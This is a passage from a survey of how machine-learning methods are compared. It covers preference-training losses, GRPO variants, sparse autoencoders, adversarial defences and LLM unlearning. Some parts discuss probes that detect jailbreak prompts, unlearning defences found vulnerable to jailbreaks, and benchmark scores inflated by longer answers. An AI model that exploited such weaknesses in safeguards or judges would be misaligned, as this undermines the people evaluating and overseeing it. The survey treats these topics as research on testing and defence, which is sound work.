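The slopes of the losses matter more than their values, because training moves the margin between the two answers in the direction that lowers the loss. At a margin of 0.5, all three methods widen it. At a margin of 2, DPO still widens it a little, SLiC doesn't change it, and IPO narrows it.

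IPO is a variant of DPO rather than a special case, because no value of β turns one into the other. The general family appeared after its best-known members, so IPO's inventors did not overlook it. But the family can easily grow, since Tang and colleagues' table lists three more standard classification losses that nobody had yet used for preferences, and each could have become a named method.

The table also shows why comparing methods at the same β can be unfair. For small margins, the strength of regularization at a given β depends on the ratio of the function's curvature to its slope at 0. Tang and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of ½ for DPO and 1 for IPO, so IPO with β = 0.1 regularizes the model about as strongly as DPO with β = 0.2.

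Tang and colleagues then trained models to summarise text, trying many values of β for each function. A larger model judged the summaries. All the functions reached a similar peak at a similar distance from the reference model, but the squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. A researcher who ran them all at β = 1 could have reported that the squared loss performed best.

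### Methods outside the family

Tang and colleagues' family covers only methods that compare two fixed answers and measure each against a reference model. It excludes SimPO and ORPO, which use no reference model, and KTO, which does not need pairs. It also excludes reinforcement learning methods, which produce new answers during training and score those. The family includes SLiC, but without the supervised term in the original method.

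Gaikwad covered a wider range of methods, 33 in all, using an algebraic procedure that either reduces a method to a standard form or produces a concrete example showing why it cannot. Ten of the methods, including DPO, have the same form. Two of the ten, SPPO and Nash-MD, come from game theory and treat training as a contest between two players, but according to Gaikwad they have the same objective as DPO. Eight methods did not reduce to a standard form. KTO was one of them because it gives different pairs different weights, while three others were outside the procedure's scope.

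Gaikwad's definition of equivalence is loose, however, because it requires only that two methods rank answers in the same order, not that they train a model in the same way. SimPO and ORPO count as equivalent, for example. Suppose the average probability per word is 0.8 for one answer and 0.7 for another. Both methods rank the first answer higher, but SimPO uses the difference in log-probability, which is 0.13, while ORPO uses the difference in log-odds, which is 0.54. When Li trained the same model with 20 methods, ORPO came first and SimPO last. Untuned settings may explain much of that gap, but the result is still a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

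### Comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the fairest comparisons in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave eight methods the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, added a β to the two that lacked one, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons.

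On an easy task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the eighth won 87%. SFT alone won 36%. The methods differed more when the 8-billion-parameter model answered the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model acts as judge:

| Type | Method | Win rate on ArenaHard |
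|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | SimPO | 21.5% |
| Pairwise | ORPO | 20.9% |
| Pairwise | IPO | 19.1% |
| Pairwise | DPO | 19.0% |
| Pointwise | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| Pointwise | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| Pointwise | NCA | 15.1% |
| Pointwise | ASFT | 13.5% |

Pairwise methods use only the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise methods also push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. If both scores rise by 5, only the pointwise loss changes. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into a top four and a bottom four, so a random ranking would produce this result with a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The same split appeared with the Mistral model, but the two groups did not separate clearly with the 3-billion-parameter model.

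Within the pairwise group, scores differed by at most 2.5 points and the margins of error overlapped. Tuning could matter more, since adding and tuning β raised ASFT's score by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. A reader choosing among these eight methods therefore has a reason to prefer a pairwise one, but little reason to prefer any particular one.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, mostly at Google. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, after consulting the inventors about which settings to vary. DPO, IPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO were among the best, as were REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and simply training the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers.

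Their experiment could not distinguish between methods that perform similarly. The models had only 2 billion parameters, and the judge was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's errors are random, a true 10-point difference between two methods' win rates appears as only 4 points, and each win rate, measured on 200 prompts, has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Li compared more variants of DPO but did not tune the methods equally. Li trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 variants, with five runs of each. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. In a smaller comparison at 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

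SimPO probably did poorly because Li set β too low, at 0.1, for a target γ of 0.5. Suppose the average log-probability per word is −0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.7 for the other. SimPO multiplies the difference of 0.2 by β, which gives 0.02, far below the target. With β = 2.5, the product is 0.5, which meets the target. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which introduced another variant, searched for SimPO's β between 2.0 and 2.5, following earlier work.

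The finding that no variant won is also weaker than it sounds. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was still not significant, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller improvements. A software error also made 12 of the 20 methods end every run with exactly the same loss, although the runs were supposed to vary randomly. Li fixed the error and reran five of the methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap about five times the larger of their standard deviations.

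DPO can be a weak baseline if its settings are wrong. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) tested a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's performance depends strongly on β and the learning rate. The best values varied with the model, the data and the benchmark, and a low loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to them. A DPO baseline that uses a β copied from another paper may therefore be poorly tuned.

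### GRPO and its variants

Since 2024 much of the naming has moved to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the program draws a group of answers and gives each a reward R, for example 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes

A = (R − μ) / s

where μ is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. GRPO works with any kind of reward, including one from human comparisons, but researchers have tested its variants mostly on problems with checkable answers.

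*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists five places where one can change GRPO and describes each named variant as GRPO with one or two of them changed. Learn the five, it advises, "and the zoo collapses". *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes several of these changes:

- Dr. GRPO drops the division by s and also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length.
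- DAPO changes the limits on how far one update can move a probability, and drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model.
- GSPO compares old and new probabilities for whole answers instead of single words.
- MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median, which makes small groups less sensitive to one unusual answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through s, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to the same prompt, when every answer is either right or wrong. GRPO divides by s, which makes its update for a prompt proportional to s. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its update is proportional to s². In a group of eight, s is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are. GRPO therefore gives the harder prompt 66% of the weight of the easier one, and Dr. GRPO gives it 44%. DAPO discards groups in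 which s is 0 because all the answers are right or all are wrong.

Dropping the division makes this part of Dr. GRPO equivalent to RLOO, a method already described by 2019. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the *other* answers in the group. In a group of eight, this gives exactly 8/7 of R − μ, and a slightly lower learning rate cancels the difference. The match is as exact as the one between harmony search and an evolution strategy. Dr. GRPO's change to the treatment of length is a separate contribution.

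Names and notation make such matches harder to see. *UNIPO* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing these algorithms, partly because each variant's paper describes its changes in its own notation.

There are fewer fair tests of GRPO variants than of DPO variants. *TIER* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, DAPO and a version of GRPO that normalises rewards over a larger batch, keeping the other settings identical. DAPO improved fastest and plain GRPO was the least steady, but all three reached high rewards. *TIER* trained only one model with each method and reported training rewards, so its results are weak evidence of small differences in final quality. Li found a much larger gap at 1.5 billion parameters, 58.0% for a version of GRPO and 39.6% for GSPO, but tuned neither.

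*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO itself with a well-tuned version of a simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model produces many answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the main test, whether or not it had drawn more answers than the simpler method.

A higher score need not mean that a model can solve new kinds of problem. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving any given problem on each try, and another always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, they score 20% and 60% on average. With ten tries, the first solves about 89% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 60%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that success over many tries can fall after reinforcement learning, so part of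 the gain comes from more reliably producing answers the original model could already produce. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) argues that flaws in the benchmarks often make reasoning appear to improve when it has not.

### Long answers and tidy answers

Benchmarks of this kind can favour a method for reasons unrelated to its purpose, as centred test functions favoured the grey wolf optimizer. The best-known case is answer length. AlpacaEval uses a language model to choose between a model's answer and a baseline's answer to the same prompt. It is fast and cheap, but developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

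*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction, which uses a statistical model of the judge. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that this statistical model predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model being evaluated and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then computes the win rate expected if the answers were equally long. If a model wins 60% of the time and the statistical model attributes the whole advantage to length, the corrected rate is 50%.

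The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction can also change which training method appears to win. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat ORPO 20.0% to 17.8% before the correction and lost 23.4% to 24.1% after it. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so an author could have reported either method as slightly better.

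Length bias is a less clear-cut fault than centre bias. A longer answer is sometimes longer because it contains something useful, and correcting for length may remove credit for that content. Moving a test function's best point, by contrast, does not change what counts as a good solution. Developers still have to manage length during training. For example, the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward of overlong answers in its RLHF stage.

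Format can distort results in the same way. Li's main score counted an answer only if it followed the expected format exactly. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by this rule and 62.9% when the program searched the whole answer for the right number. SFT raised the first score to 18.4% but lowered the second to about 45%.

The same problem affects SimPO's success at 7 billion parameters. Under the strict rule, SimPO scored 85.8% and SFT 76.4%. Under the lenient rule, Li's figures imply about 80.9% and 80.3%. Nearly all of the nine-point lead came from tidier answers rather than better mathematics, though tidier answers may be worth having.

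### A loss function proposed by a language model

Once Tang and colleagues had reduced several methods to the choice of one function, a program could search for that function. Four months later, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) ran such a search in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. Their loop was much like LLaMEA's, except that the language model wrote loss functions and they scored each one by training a model with it. They named the best loss function DiscoPOP and reported that it performed as well as the best existing methods and also did well on tasks not used in the search.

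DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ, in proportions that depend on the margin. The exponential loss had been standard in classification since the 1990s and was the first of the three unused functions in Tang and colleagues' table. They had also tested it alone and found it at most slightly better than the others once they had tuned β. Like cuckoo search, DiscoPOP combined known parts, though the blend may still be new and useful.

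*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that Lu and colleagues scored candidate losses directly on the final task. It instead searched for losses on simulated robots and then transferred the result to language models, which makes it harder for a loss to succeed by fitting one language benchmark.

### The case for the variants

Defenders of these methods can say that each responded to a specific fault, which is rarely true of metaphor-named metaheuristics. Some of these faults are easy to demonstrate. In the earlier example, the preferred answer became twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, and the bracket in the DPO loss was log 4. If the preferred answer instead falls to 80% of its original probability and the rejected one to 20%, the bracket is again log 4. The loss is the same in both cases, so DPO can make good answers less likely while its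 loss improves. Lambert (2025) calls this problem preference displacement in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) addresses this problem by adding two terms that push the preferred answer's score toward a positive target and the rejected answer's score toward a negative one. The problem is real and the solution is logical, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison on ArenaHard, Cal-DPO scored 15.2% and DPO scored 19.0%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise terms such as these use some of the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly.

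IPO's inventors also had a clear reason to propose a new method. If people always prefer one answer to another, DPO keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, whatever the value of β. Tang and colleagues reproduced this with three answers and perfectly consistent preferences. DPO moved toward giving the best answer every time, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model. They add that real preferences are almost never so consistent, and that DPO behaves reasonably well in practice.

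Dr. GRPO more plausibly fixes a problem that matters in ordinary use. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 words receives a tenth of the correction per word that a wrong answer of 100 words does. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dr. GRPO removes the division, which is a small change with a clear reason, and an ablation can test it.

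Companies often have records of users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on single answers. KTO can train on these records directly, while DPO cannot use them until someone arranges them in pairs. This is an advantage for KTO even if it doesn't score higher. Li's comparison used only pairs, so it could not measure this advantage.

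## Sparse autoencoders and steering methods against simple baselines (2023 to 2026)

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for examining the internals of language models, have asked both which variant is best and whether SAEs in general are more useful than much simpler tools. Researchers who compare preference-training methods mostly ask only the first question.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

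A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so examining the numbers one at a time reveals little. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list because each concept has its own direction, a particular combination of the numbers, and only a few directions are in use at once.

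An SAE is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. The SAE turns the activations x into a much longer list h, whose entries are its "features", and then rebuilds x from h:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

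‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers usually work this out afterwards by showing a language model texts that activate a feature and asking for a description.

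### What the variants changed

The penalty also makes the SAE's activations too small. In the example, setting the third feature to 4.95 instead of 5 lowers the total loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Gated SAEs (May 2024) reduce this shrinkage by using one calculation to decide which features are active and another to set their strength.

The penalty also gives developers only indirect control over how many features are active at once. Three variants from June and July 2024 control this number by changing the rule for which values are kept. The table shows each rule applied to two tokens with four features each.

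| Variant | Rule | Token A: 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 | Token B: 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ReLU) | Keep every positive value | All four | All four |
| TopK, k = 2 | Keep the two largest values for each token | 3.0, 1.4 | 0.8, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | Keep the four largest values across both tokens | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | Keep values above a threshold | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.8 |

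TopK uses a fixed number of features for every token, while BatchTopK lets a complicated token use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU also lets the number vary. The two methods are similar in this respect because BatchTopK's cut-off for the whole batch works like a threshold shared by all features, although in practice JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Matryoshka SAEs (December 2024) address a different problem, feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words beginning with S might work for 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs nested inside it, each of which must rebuild the activations on its own,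 so the features in the smallest one have to stay general.

The inventors presented all of these as changes to the SAE, so it was clear without a component-based analysis that a JumpReLU SAE, for example, is an SAE with a different activation function. The field differs sharply from metaheuristics in this respect. But inventors mostly compared SAEs with other SAEs, usually by how well each rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. Some metaheuristics authors similarly compared mammal-based algorithms only with one another.

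### Better reconstruction and better tools

An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate feature for each one, but it would explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reconstruction is a good guide in less extreme cases by training more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and scoring them on eight measures. With 40 to 200 active features, the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on the usual training measures do not reliably improve practical results.

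Some of the newer measures were unreliable too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them after helping to create SAEBench. Two did badly, both of which delete the features most related to a concept and check the effect on classifiers:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks that the classifier for that concept gets worse while others do not.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that wrongly relies on, say, gender to predict a person's profession, and checks that deleting the gender features improves it.

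When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 50 features deleted, one widely used SAE had an average TPP score of 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin advises against using either measure. Matryoshka SAEs led on five measures, including these two, so the evidence for their advantage now comes from the other three.

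Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version did best with each seed. A researcher who trains each version only once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

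### Probes for known concepts

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether the user intends harm. The simple baseline is logistic regression on the raw activations. An SAE probe uses only the SAE features most related to what is being predicted. If these features correspond to real concepts, SAE probes should have an advantage when training data are scarce or misleading.

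Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to ordinary methods improves results on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then picked again with SAE probes included. When training data were plentiful, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes did not help with few training examples or unbalanced classes either. With wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

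They traced one failure to a feature for the phrase "living room" that did not respond to the French translation. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The feature's AUC was 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the phrase into French.

The results of Kantamneni and colleagues depended considerably on the strength of the baseline. When both SAE probes and baselines read only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use it too. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", but early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

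Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight versions of the SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply), and tested the probes on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

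One reason was that the SAEs lost information. On the new data, a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction had an AUC about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe on the real activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem came from poorly trained SAEs rather than the task, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. They stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless.

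People who had developed the methods under test worked on both studies. Senthooran Rajamanoharan was the lead author of the papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Neel Nanda helped develop BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Both studies appeared within about a year and a half of the 2023 papers that made SAEs popular. By contrast, Weyland published the first detailed critique of harmony search nine years after the algorithm was introduced, and its inventor defended the algorithm.

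### Steering

Researchers can also use directions to change what a model does. To steer a model toward a concept, they add a multiple of a direction w to its activations while it writes:

x → x + αw

The direction can come from an SAE feature or from a much simpler calculation, the difference in means. For example, if the average activations are (4, 1) for texts about baseball and (1, 1) for other texts, the difference is (3, 0), which scales to the direction (1, 0). A larger α makes the model write more about baseball but follow instructions less well.

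*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The benchmark also tested how well each method detected the concepts.

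| Method | Steering score | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
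| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues reported that prompting beat their own new method, ReFT-r1, at steering and that the difference in means did about as well as ReFT-r1 at detection.

The two SAE rows show that inaccurate descriptions caused much of the detection gap. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

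In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

The result shows that some SAE features steer well, which AxBench had given little reason to expect. It does not overturn the AxBench ranking, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, while a user normally starts with a concept that may not have one. Their concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. When they used 100 random features with the original descriptions, the results were about as poor as in AxBench.

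### Random networks and random features

Developers had often defended SAEs by saying that people can understand their features. To measure this, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

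This is possible because a random network still responds differently to different words. An SAE can learn a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday", and a description of that feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual score does not measure this difference.

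Other measures are better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. In a similar test on one Pythia model, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs from the trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability than SAEs from a random network, but much higher on sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can identify a concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In their best-known comparison, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An editing test might involve making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

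The randomised SAEs were less random than these figures suggest. In the version that did best overall, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Training could therefore bring a direction that began at right angles to a concept to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation in the activations that the SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, so their test casts the most doubt on that measure.

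Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. The choice of variant therefore made a large difference here, even though the reconstruction scores were about the same. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

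### Finding unexpected concepts

Probes and the difference in means need labelled examples, so researchers must already know which concept to look for. An SAE learns its features without labels, so its defenders argue that it is better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Most of the comparisons above tested known concepts.

Smith and colleagues had a similar experience during their own unsuccessful project. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE feature.

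Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. In another dataset, features that responded to punctuation led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human-written texts with a space.

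They later showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems. This weakens the case for SAEs, but by then they already knew what to look for from using the SAE. A fairer test would give two teams the same unfamiliar dataset and the same amount of time, with one team using SAEs and the other using simpler tools.

Smith and colleagues still see promise in using SAEs to audit models and investigate puzzling behavior. Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes, in which researchers used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Each study examined a single example. In the regular expression study, the SAE beat the baselines when labelled data were scarce, but Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat niche because regular expressions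 are a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

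## Defences and unlearning methods under stronger tests (2017 to 2026)

A weak baseline can make a tool for inspecting models look useful. A method for protecting a model also needs a tester who tries hard to make it fail. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" to pictures. A barely noticeable change to the pixels can make a classifier give the wrong label, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have published many named defences against these, particularly since 2017. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong.

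### Testing a defence with knowledge of it

The standard test uses the gradient to make a series of small changes to a correctly labelled picture, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the test no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but this test can't find them.

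Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven made the gradient useless in some such way. They adapted the test to each defence and kept to the limits on pixel changes that its inventors had set. Four of the seven, tested on their own, got no pictures right, two others got 5% and 9% right, and the last got 55%. The remaining two of the nine relied on adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The better of them kept 47% accuracy, and the test did not refute its inventors' claims.

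A tester therefore has to know how a defence works and design the test around it. Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a good result comes from a faulty test. One sign is that accuracy stays above zero even when the tester may change the picture without limit. It should fall to zero, because the tester could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat.

Testing habits soon improved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no inventors designed tests specifically for their own defences in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Inventors had often reused a test that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Many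 also claimed that their defence strengthened adversarial training, but many of these combinations did worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail overall.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made results comparable by running the same standard test on every entry, as shared test functions had done for optimizers. The test, AutoAttack, runs four automatic attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the four attacks fool it on 250, 40, 5 and 5 of them. That leaves 600 pictures, so its robust accuracy is 60%. This figure is an upper limit because a better attack might find more failures, and the leaderboard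 also records any lower figure that outsiders obtain. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence that automatic attacks cannot judge reliably, such as those with zero gradients or random behaviour.

By 2021 the best RobustBench entry for one collection of small pictures had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. Athalye and colleagues had measured their 47% on the same pictures, with almost the same limit on pixel changes. The leading entries refined adversarial training with larger networks or more data, much as refinements of older methods won the optimization competitions. RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, but it lists only robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary classifiers as a baseline. On unaltered pictures, the newest robust models came closer to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers than early ones did, but a substantial gap remained.

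Defences for language models have had mixed results in newer tests. Fan, Wang and colleagues re-tested three in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions about dangerous biology. Latent adversarial training (LAT) did not consistently improve on the method it extends. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) made the model more robust but much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. Representation rerouting (RR) belonged to a family of methods that was generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than some simpler methods.

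### How unlearning methods work

Fan and colleagues treated all three as forms of unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The surest way to do this would be to train a new model without the unwanted data, but this usually costs too much. Most methods instead minimize

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the *forget set*, the data it should unlearn. L_retain is low when the model still does well on the *retain set*, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

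Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only the forget term, which is log π(y|x), the log-probability of the unwanted answer. If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the term falls from −2.3 to −6.9, and it has no lower limit. Training therefore keeps lowering it after the model has stopped giving the answer, and eventually the model writes gibberish. Gradient difference adds a retain term to limit the damage.

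Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a gentler forget term, NPO:

L_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is π(y|x) divided by the same probability under the original model. NPO pushes down the answer's log-probability with 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times the strength of gradient ascent. This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 0.5, it drops to 0.18 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. As β approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 for any r, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent.

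*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO, which removes the original model from NPO's formula and averages the log-probability over the answer's length, the same two changes that SimPO made to DPO. The paper argues that comparison with the original model biases NPO and limits how well it unlearns. Three of NPO's four inventors also worked on SimNPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of the probabilities of its answers. Its forget term is

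‖M(x) − c·u‖²

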